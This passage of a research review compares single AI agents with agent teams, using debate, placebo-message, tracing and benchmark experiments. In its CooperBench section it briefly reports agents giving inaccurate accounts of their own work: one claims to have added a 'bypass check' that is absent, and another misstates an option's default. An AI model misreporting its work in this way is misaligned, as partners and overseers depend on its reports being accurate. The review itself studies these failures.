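Teams did better against single agents when the experimenters damaged the text the agents worked from in some ways. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent led when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the sequential team led when 70% were. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect, but the single agent stayed ahead when tokens were deleted or when the text contained irrelevant sentences on similar topics. These results partly support Tran and Kiela's prediction about damaged contexts, but they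 come from one model and an artificial kind of damage.

### Agents that use tools

When a task involves searching company filings or repairing a program, rather than answering a question from memory, agents can divide the labour and several of them can look for information at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six such tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents in an *independent* team never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs together. Agents in a *decentralized* team discuss the task as equals. A *centralized* team has a coordinator that directs the other agents, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and some discussion between workers.

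| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Planning in a version of Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
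| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |

The financial tasks suit a team because they divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a company while another studies its official filings and a third looks at its operations. But communication seems to account for less than half of the gain. The independent team, whose members exchanged no messages, achieved about 70% of the centralized team's improvement.

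The Minecraft tasks show the opposite. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a job worth delegating. Messages coordinating the other two jobs fit this report's definition of busywork and used up tokens the team needed for planning.

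The independent team came last on five of the six tasks, but it is a weak baseline for testing whether messages help agents that work in parallel. It simply joins the agents' outputs together, so it can't discard a bad one as a vote or an automatic test could. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of discussion from the value of any sensible method of choosing between results.

The token budgets are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues state that single agents and teams had the same total number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt, yet the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns. Judging by their figures for successes per thousand tokens, the centralized team also used about three times as many tokens as a single agent to reach nearly the same success rate. If the teams used more tokens, their losses to single agents are stronger evidence against using teams,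 and some of their gain on the financial tasks may come from extra computation.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a task's problems. This is plausible because a capable agent leaves few mistakes for other agents to correct, but doesn't reduce the overhead of coordinating them.

The 45% threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. In the formula, the benefit of more agents depends on 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. This reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or a raw score of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

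A more basic problem is that there were only six tasks, and results on the same task tend to resemble one another. After allowing for this, Kim and colleagues no longer count the term that makes the benefit of teamwork fade as a confirmed effect. The single agent's score still strongly predicts the team's score, but it would do so even if the benefit never faded, because a task that is easy for one agent is also easy for a team.

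The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings (94%) of model and task, drawn from the software-repair and command-line tests. Each pairing had only 20 problems, though, so the individual scores have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that a team will help, since single agents averaged 34.4% on the command-line tests and centralized teams did worse. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system and not as a universal principle.

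*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026) suggests that the rule may not carry over to customer service. It compared single agents with teams on helping a simulated customer under a written policy. The single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested, and much cheaper. One likely reason is that customers reveal what they know a little at a time, so the work is hard to divide in advance. However, only two of the combinations fell clearly below 45%, and replacing the simulated customer turned one tie into a ten-point lead for the team.

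### What these comparisons leave out

In most of the debate experiments, every agent receives the same material and answers short questions with one right answer. By the information argument in the previous section, an ideal reasoner can't learn anything new from messages under these conditions. These experiments are a good test of whether discussion improves reasoning, but they don't test whether a team can divide a large job or combine facts that only some members have. Dividing the work doesn't guarantee success either. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

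Voting may not be possible on longer tasks. Five agents asked to repair a billing program will probably write five different repairs, so there is no most common one to choose. Choi and colleagues had this problem with news summaries, so they compared the best summary from each round instead and found little change as the debate went on. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with several independent attempts plus one more model call that selects or combines them. If the team can use an automatic test, the alternative should be able to use it too.

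The models are another limitation. Choi and colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the MMLU-Pro experiment used one with 8 billion. Even the strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. If the threshold Kim and colleagues found holds, better models will gain less from teamwork on any given task. But people also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. The results therefore don't show that teams will become useless as models improve.

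Finally, an average can hide large differences. Across all six tasks, the teams tested by Kim and colleagues scored 0.3% below single agents on average, but this combines large gains on financial analysis with large losses in Minecraft. This can also happen within one task. On the harder question set with 1,000 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.1% alone and 28.7% as a sequential team, a difference of 52 questions. The single agent got 124 questions right that the team missed, and the team got 72 right that the single agent missed.

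The reasoning on those questions suggests that using a team helped on some and hurt on others. When only the team succeeded, it had considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. The right answer appeared in the team's reasoning in 42% of these cases and in the single agent's in 12.5%. When only the single agent succeeded, the team had often strayed from the question. In 23 cases, the team found the right answer but left it out of its final reply.

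Even so, the 72 successes can't all be credited to talk. A single agent that gets a question wrong may get it right after a small change in wording, and the team's prompts differed from the single agent's in many ways besides the messages. To find out which successes depended on the messages, an experimenter would have to rerun the same team with the messages removed or altered.

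## Experiments that remove, swap or trace messages

A message can describe its sender's plans accurately and still make no difference to the agent that receives it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) say that an agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Suppose agent A writes "I'll check the tax table next" and then checks it. The message is a reliable signal, but agent B has listened only if it would have acted differently without the message. Only listening shows that the message mattered, and a transcript alone can't establish that B listened.

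Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks, not language models, to play a game by trial and error. In each round, the two agents could send each other symbols before choosing their actions, and a table of payoffs that changed every round set their rewards. After training, an agent's symbol helped predict its own next action, as if the agent were announcing its move. The researchers then trained new pairs in which each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. These agents couldn't communicate, yet their symbols predicted their actions about as well as before.

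Although no other agent used the symbols, they were related to the sender's actions because the same internal layers produced both. When separate networks produced them, the relation almost disappeared. A language model also uses one network to write its messages and choose its actions, so accurate status updates are weak evidence that another agent uses them.

### Three ways to change a message

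To test whether an agent listens to a message, an experimenter goes back to just before the agent reads it, changes only the message and lets the team continue. The experimenter then compares the result with what happens when the message is unchanged. The comparison can show different things depending on what replaces the message.

The simplest test is to delete a message and see what difference receiving it made, but this removes more than the content. The receiver also has less to read and perhaps less reason to reconsider. Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so an agent may do badly with a blank where it expects a message, even if the message contained nothing useful.

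A *placebo message* deals with much of this problem. It looks like an ordinary message and is about as long, but its content comes from another case. If B receives a colleague's report on a payroll program, it still has a report to read, but it can't learn from that report what is wrong with the billing program. If B does better with the real message than with the placebo, the improvement came from the message's content.

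The experimenter can also replace A's message with one that B writes itself, using the same amount of computation. If B does just as well with its own message, the owner didn't need A to write one, even though A's message may have been correct and helpful.

Suppose B repairs the program in 50% of runs with no message, 45% with a placebo, 58% with a message it wrote itself and 60% with A's message. A's message raises the success rate by 10 points, which combines a loss of 5 from receiving any message with a gain of 15 from the relevant content. But B could have supplied most of that content itself, so having a second agent adds only 2 points.

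Differences like these can also arise by chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays saved social deduction games with some of the speeches reworded. Its model can respond differently to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the design includes replays with no rewording to measure how much the outcome varies anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026) take the same precaution in *ReplayRCA* when they test whether correcting one action would have rescued a failed run. They continue the run five times with the correction and five times with the original action, and credit the correction only with the difference, because the agent might succeed on a second try without it.

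Replacement text can also fail because it doesn't fit. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that, in the reasoning of single models, handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other contexts had little effect on the model's decision, while sentences the model generated for that point had much larger effects. A model may recognise borrowed text as out of place and correct for it. If agents do the same with a placebo message, the test becomes closer to deleting the original message than the experimenter intended.

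### Messages that agents heed without becoming more accurate

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used several such changes to study debates among three copies of a small open-weight model. As a control, they had the agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

The agents did influence one another's choices. When Qwen3.5-9B disagreed with another agent, the odds of it choosing the other agent's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 if it read only that agent's final answer, and about 3.7 if it read only the reasoning. Labelling the other agent's response as Qwen3.5-9B's own earlier response, without changing the text, also roughly doubled the odds in favour of that response.

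The researchers also interrupted agents right after they read the messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answer during a debate, 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (52% against 35%) and large for Gemma 4 E4B (49% against 13%). Agents therefore seem to write much of their reasoning for a change of mind after making the choice, so a careful written response to a colleague's argument doesn't show that careful thought produced the change.

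This influence improved accuracy only slightly. Depending on the model, debate scored 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher than a vote on the agents' first answers, and the vote took less computation. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. These debates would have looked successful if the experiment had measured only whether messages changed the agents' answers.

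### When opposite effects cancel

In some experimental teams of AI agents, one model passes its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, directly to another instead of writing a message. These *latent* messages are meant to carry more information than words can. People can't read them, so experiments on their effects are especially useful.

Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested a relay of this kind with two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The final agent answered each question with no message, with the real latent message, with a message it had produced itself, and with four placebos taken from other questions in the same test. Zhang and Emu measured accuracy, how far each change of message shifted the final agent's predictions, and whether the message revealed if the sender's own answer was right.

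The table gives the effects on accuracy in percentage points. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and ARC-C contains multiple-choice science questions. The first column of numbers is the sum of the other two, apart from rounding.

| Test and model | Real message against none | Placebo against none | Real message against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
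| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-C, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, the real message lowered accuracy by one point. That small drop combines two larger effects. Receiving a message about another problem lowered accuracy by more than six points, and relevant content restored about five. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. A developer who tested only deletion would see just the one-point drop and might remove the channel. Knowing both effects, the developer might instead keep the content and look for a less disruptive way to deliver it.

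The MATH-500 results show why gains from messages should also be tested against a placebo. Messages raised the smaller model's score by 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. Any worked problem of the same kind may help the receiver, or the message may make it reason differently. Only 6.67 points of the gain (interval 0.42 to 12.50) depended on content about the actual question.

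Replacing the real message with the receiver's own gave less consistent results. On GSM8K, the smaller model did two points better with its own message, which could easily be chance. On MATH-500, the larger model did ten points better with the other agent's message than with its own, and Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content specific to the question adds little. But by the same figures, the receiver's own message was no better than no message, while a placebo message about another problem added eight points. That is hard to explain, and with only 40 questions, ten points is four answers. All the tests were small, with 40 to 100 questions each, so the experiment is better evidence that effects can cancel out than that they do in any particular kind of team.

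### Five agents with parts of the evidence

Placebo tests are most informative when agents hold different evidence because, by the information argument, that is when messages can tell them something new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a test on the *hidden profile*, a design that psychologists introduced in 1985 to study human groups. Five agents choose the best of four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. All the agents see the same four criteria, which favour the wrong candidate, called the decoy. The other six criteria favour the right candidate, but each agent sees only two of them.

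Suppose the decoy scores 5 on each shared criterion and 2 on each of the others, and the right candidate scores the reverse. An agent that adds up its six criteria gets 24 for the decoy and 18 for the right candidate, but across all ten criteria the right candidate wins 38 to 32. Agents that reason correctly from what they can see will therefore choose the decoy unless they share their private evidence.

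Llama 3.1 8B produced these results on 200 questions. With four candidates, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call that sees all ten criteria | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among five independent answers | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 independent answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

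Debate beat both the vote among five answers, which used far fewer tokens, and the vote among 30, which used almost as many. Those comparisons alone are not good evidence that the agents pooled what they knew, because voting works unusually badly on this task. Every agent's evidence points to the same wrong candidate, so a single answer was right 14% of the time, and adding votes made the wrong candidate more likely to win. Anything that made the agents reconsider their first answers could beat a vote, even if it gave them no useful information.

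The placebo messages came from debates about other questions, but the four candidates had the same names in every question, so a placebo could still push an agent towards one of them. When all five agents had named the decoy, each abandoned it 4% of the time after reading the other agents' real messages, but 63% of the time after reading placebos. The placebo debates scored close to the roughly 25% expected from scattering answers across four candidates.

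The agents were therefore using the real messages, but mostly as confirmation of a wrong answer. Debate scored 6.5 points below the placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 14.9 points below to 1.3 above, and the placebo debates used 48% more tokens, so the result doesn't establish that relevant messages were worse than irrelevant ones. Still, debate's lead over voting is no evidence that the agents pooled their evidence, because the real messages would have had to beat the placebos to show that. A score below chance also makes it unlikely that the agents were combining their evidence well.

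The model could add up the scores when it had them all, as the 92.5% shows, so the agents' difficulty was in sharing the evidence and using it. Debate was right on 4 of the 12 questions (33%) where the agents disclosed all their private criteria, and on 17% of the rest. This suggests that disclosure helps but isn't enough, although 12 questions are too few to be sure. In a smaller trial with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a single call with the full evidence got all 50 questions right and debate got none. That model put 94% of its text into private reasoning, which the other agents couldn't read.

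Two other comparisons were slightly more favorable to debate. On the academic questions of MMLU-Pro, where all the agents see the same material, debate scored 1.7 points higher with real messages than with placebos, at almost the same cost. On 80 programming tasks whose requirements Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided among three agents, scores were 8.7 points higher with real messages than with placebos (interval −1.3 to 18.8). The programming result is consistent with the agents passing on useful requirements, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

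### Tracing back from a success

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search a finished run for the actions that led to its success, instead of rerunning the team. Their benchmark has 100 main tasks in an online role-playing game, each with 3 to 20 agents. The agents have different skills, supplies and starting places, and they can't see one another's observations, so they have to coordinate by chat. A program checks the final state of the game to decide whether they succeeded.

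The measure, called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, works backwards from the goal:

1. An LLM judge identifies the action or actions that directly achieved the goal.
2. The judge then reads the actions of each round, from last to first, and marks any that enabled an action it has already marked.
3. The score is the number of marked actions divided by the number of all actions, with each chat message counting as one action.

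In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. Each log makes four sticks. The trace starts with the crafting of the staff and works back through the crafting of the sticks, the transfer of the logs and the felling of the trees. In the published example, the trace includes 12 of the team's 27 actions, for a score of 44%. The other 15 neither achieved the goal nor, in the judge's view, helped an action that did.

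The paper's headline result is that even with the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, less than a third of the agents' actions (0.320) contributed to completing the task. But this is an average over all 100 tasks, and a failed task scores zero however the agents spent their time. Gemini completed 52% of the tasks, so the average for successful runs is about 0.62 (0.320 / 0.52), close to the 0.609 that Shu and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

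| Model | Tasks completed | Contributing actions, failures as zero | Contributing actions, successes only | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 32.0% | 60.9% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 20.6% | 57.1% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 12.5% | about 62.5% | 7.5 |

The paper doesn't give DeepSeek's figure for successful runs, so the one in the table comes from the same division. Shu and colleagues describe nearly 88% of DeepSeek's actions as wasted, but that number mostly reflects the 80% of tasks it failed. By the figure in the table, DeepSeek used its actions about as well as the others when it succeeded.

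Scoring every failure as zero also hides partial progress. Gemini's teams met 71.5% of the tasks' checkpoints on average, counting every success as 100%, which implies that they met about 41% of the checkpoints in the tasks they failed. A team that gathers four of the five logs it needs has made progress, even though the program correctly marks the task as a failure. The headline figure therefore combines success and efficiency, and doesn't measure what share of the agents' activity was busywork.

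It also counts messages together with walking, mining and fighting, so it doesn't measure the value of talk in particular. *AgentWorld* has better evidence on that from a test that switched off chat for the whole team. Gemini's success rate was 22.9% without chat and 52.0% with it. A single run of 100 tasks can't produce 22.9%, but 8 successes out of 35 would, so the run without chat probably used the 35-task subset on which the full team scored 54.3%. The loss is large compared with either figure. Giving every agent a written plan in advance didn't make up for the missing chat, since teams with a plan but no chat scored 17.6%. Agents that couldn't report progress had no way to fix the plan when it went wrong. CooperBench, a benchmark for software teams, also includes runs without messages.

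However, a team that needs chat can still waste much of it. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini but completed fewer tasks. Shu and colleagues classified 61 communication errors in Gemini's runs, and the most common kind, at 38%, was stale or redundant messages, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

### Rerunning a conversation or judging it

Reruns give more direct evidence of what a message did, but an experiment needs many of them. Testing each of forty messages with five altered and five unaltered reruns takes 400 reruns, and five of each kind can reveal only a large effect. The experimenter also has to restore the environment to its earlier state. Canale and Soulis could do this because their agents worked in a simulated online shop, where a program repeated the recorded actions and checked that every result was identical. This isn't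 possible with a live website or an email that a customer has already read.

Tracing needs only the original transcript and roughly one judge call per round. Its weakness is that the judge decides what caused what by reading the transcript. To check these decisions, Shu and colleagues asked one person to label 84 actions from 11 tasks under the same instructions. The person agreed with the judge on 69 actions (82%, Cohen's kappa 0.64). Two judge models agreed about as well, with a kappa of 0.66 over 7,298 decisions. Three judges ranked the four agent models in the same order.

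This reasonable agreement shows that readers apply the instructions consistently, but not that the actions they marked made a difference. The person and the judge read the same record, and neither saw what would have happened without those actions. Canale and Soulis describe how far labels and effects can differ when models diagnose failed runs. They cite a finding that always blaming the last step matches the labels in existing tests 67% to 96% of the time. When they forced a strong model to make its correction at the last step, its score for rescuing runs fell by 17 points.

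The judge is also told to count any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on the share of useful actions. That holds only if the judge rarely overlooks useful work. An agent that finds a mine empty and saves the others a trip leaves much less evidence of its usefulness than one that delivers a log.

Both methods handle redundant messages poorly. Suppose two miners each tell the smith where to find coal. A judge will probably mark both messages as contributing, although the smith needed only one. If a rerun deletes one message at a time, neither appears to matter, because the smith still has the other. Only deleting both shows that the smith needed one of them. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) uses this pattern as a test for redundancy. If several messages are redundant, deleting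 the group should cut the behaviour under study to half its usual rate or less, while deleting the strongest single message should leave at least half the usual rate. Testing every possible group is infeasible, since forty messages already form 780 pairs.

An owner testing the forty messages about the billing program could use tracing to choose which reruns to pay for. If a judge marks six messages as useful, the owner can delete those six together in one set of reruns and only the other thirty-four in another. If the team repairs the program just as often without the thirty-four, that is much better evidence of busywork than the judge's opinion that they didn't help.

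## Agent teams against single agents on tasks with checkable results

An owner deciding between one agent and a team can give both the same job and see whose result passes the tests. Unlike a rerun with altered messages, this compares the entire setups, including how the developer divides the job and what each agent can see, so a team can lose even if its messages help.

### Two agents and two features

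*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with single agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each task asks for two new features in the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and they are compatible, since for each group of features the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

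Each agent in a pair is assigned one feature and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can't see each other's assignments or code, but they can exchange messages at any time. When both have finished, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. If the standard merging tool doesn't produce a program that passes, the benchmark tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and then uses a small model trained to settle trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both sets of tests. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

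| Model | One agent | Two agents | Pair's successes as a share of the single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48.3%) | 183 (28.1%) | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47.1%) | 168 (25.8%) | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36.2%) | 91 (14.0%) | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (21.6%) | 87 (13.3%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6.3%) | 30 (4.6%) | 73% |

Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the single agents did better than the pairs even though a pair could take twice as many actions in total.

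The single agent had another advantage because it could run the program with both features in place and fix whatever went wrong. Neither member of a pair ever saw the merged program. Human programmers usually merge their work, then test and fix it. The results therefore show how well agents coordinate by message alone, and pairs that could test the merged code might do considerably better.

On 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, part of this decline is expected because more features had to work. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, all of them would work in 69% of runs with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual scores with three and four agents are lower, which suggests that each feature also became less likely to work as the team grew.

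### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the messaging tool. Agents that had the tool spent as much as 20% of their steps on it, split about equally between plans, questions and updates, but none of the five models did significantly better with it. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks with or without the tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with it and 27.3% without.

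The messages did reduce merge conflicts. With the standard merging tool alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of the tasks if they could talk and 13.9% if they couldn't. But adding a simple rule that keeps both agents' lines raised the silent pairs' score by 12.8 points and the talking pairs' by only 6.2, which removed the difference. The messages could therefore be useful only to developers whose tools lack that rule.

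No merging rule can settle a disagreement about what the program should do. One pair of agents worked on a function in Jinja, a tool for generating text from templates, that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included the first agent's option in its own changes but reported that it was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues argue that a single message stating the right default would have prevented the failure.

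The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The instructions were to prevent merge conflicts, give exact files and line numbers, and send a final status update. They didn't include agreeing on how the features should behave. The agents may have been following instructions in some of their talk about line numbers and in some of the repetitive updates that the researchers list among the communication errors.

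Pairs that planned early and specifically had fewer conflicts. Those that put a plan in the first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. This difference was significant in seven of eight difficulty bands, so easier tasks alone don't explain it. The more successful runs also mentioned more line numbers (32.6 against 22.5 on average) and more file paths (13.1 against 10.0). Runs without conflicts contained about two plans for every question, and runs with conflicts about 1.3. But the researchers didn't randomly assign pairs to plan first, and a run without conflicts can still fail. The Jinja agents failed even though they gave each other many line numbers.

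In another run, an agent promised to add a "bypass check" at lines 100–104 of a file and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't have verified it, because the agents worked on separate copies. This looks like a false report of success, but code can also disappear for other reasons. In a different run, one agent added two functions and its partner rewrote the surrounding code. The changes merged without conflicts, yet the functions were gone. To tell these cases apart, an owner needs to see each agent's own changes as well as the merged result.

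Zhu had expected agents that could "speak English" to coordinate more closely. Instead, Stanford HAI reports, their fluency often masked failures.

### Newer models and lead agents

Scores on CooperBench have risen since January 2026. *Relic* (2026) presents a system for organising agent teams and reports results on 469 of the tasks, after excluding broken ones. Ordinary pairs succeeded on 59.1%, a team with a lead agent on 74.4% and *Relic*'s own pairs on 79.1%. That comparison has no score for a single agent, but a smaller one, on 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, does. The single agent succeeded on 26 tasks, an ordinary pair on 13 and a *Relic* pair on 28. A newer model thus still succeeded only half as often in an ordinary pair as alone, and better organisation made up the loss. The *Relic* pair's lead of two tasks over the single agent is too small to show that the second agent helped.

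*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) shows how easily differences of this size arise by chance. It compared two systems whose agents shared information in different ways with a third whose agents shared none. On the first attempt at each task, the agents had nothing to share yet, so all three systems should have performed alike. But any two of them had different outcomes on 26 to 39 of the 100 tasks.

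OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a different kind of team, in which a lead agent hands parts of a job to helpers and assembles what they return. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested such teams on building 50 complete web applications. The lead could use up to five helpers at once. Other agents tested each finished application by clicking through it in a browser, and its score was the share of tests it passed.

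| Model and reasoning effort | Score, single agent | Score, team | Cost per app, single agent | Cost per app, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the first gain, 7.3 points for Sol at medium effort, was statistically significant, and the developer could perhaps have achieved most of it by spending the extra money on having one agent think for longer. As a rough estimate, a straight line between Sol's two single-agent results puts a single agent costing $3.07 at about 83.5%, close to the team's 84.9%.

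Much of the teams' extra cost came from rereading, because the system sent each helper's copy of the specification and working notes to the model again at every call. Sol's teams saved time at maximum effort, finishing in a median of 28 minutes instead of 38 for a single agent. Opus's teams worked in waves of builders and testers and took longer than a single agent, up to 174 minutes instead of 75.

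### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the largest gain for a team. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum, where they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared the team with its usual method of pointing independent agents at different sections of the code.

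With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when counting only flaws in the core code. Dividing all the team's tokens by the number of core-code flaws it found gives about 200,000 per flaw. That is still fewer than 310,000, but the independent agents' rate is imprecise because it is based on only 21 flaws.

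The team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were in both sets, which is more than half of the independent agents' total but less than 5% of the team's. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary.

The experiment doesn't show how much the forum contributed. The agents in the team built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which communication might have helped them do. But unlike the independent agents, they could also search wherever they liked. Separating these explanations would require testing 45 agents with the same freedom and budget but no forum. The model mattered too, since a team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

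### Work that depends on other agents' work

Anthropic points out that the agents it had looking for flaws didn't rely on one another, so if one missed a flaw, the others' work didn't suffer. To test teams whose members do depend on each other, it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy browser game. Some groups organised themselves, some received prescribed roles, and some had an agent acting as chief executive. All three arrangements produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

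Some of these teams looked very different when measured by activity. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as *pull requests*, which take effect only once someone merges them. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few of these were resolved. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files, which avoided conflicts. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. The games were still poor, so a high merge rate shows that agents' changes fitted together, not that they were worth making.

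Agents that run on the same model also tend to duplicate one another's work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work on the program) with the same name. In another group asked to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

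Anthropic's other test of dependence used the hidden-profile design described in the previous section, in which the evidence all the agents hold favours the wrong choice. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The Mythos 5 result shows that agents can pool much of what they know, but a developer who can give one agent all the facts would still get better results that way.

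### When each agent serves a different person

In these experiments, all the agents on a team want the same outcome. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each act for a different user but have to share something limited. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and have announced the release of 74 as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In one environment, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, programmers' agents share a queue for getting changes into a release before a deadline, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip.

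The main comparison is between a team and a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives every user's request. For the first two environments, the table shows how much the completed work was worth as a share of the maximum possible value. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
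|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal-assistant environment, one user in each group makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did. The coordinators' success doesn't seem to come from more computation, since Opus 5 teams that can exchange messages use about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens needed to run all the MAMUBench scenarios once in every arrangement.

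Messages helped in some environments and not in others. In the computing budget environment, Opus 5 teams scored 30% with messages and 7% without. In the clinic environment, teams using four of the five models did as well or better without messages, and Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without them and 69.5% with them. The clinic's agents could all read shared notes about the patients, so they had another way to learn what they needed.

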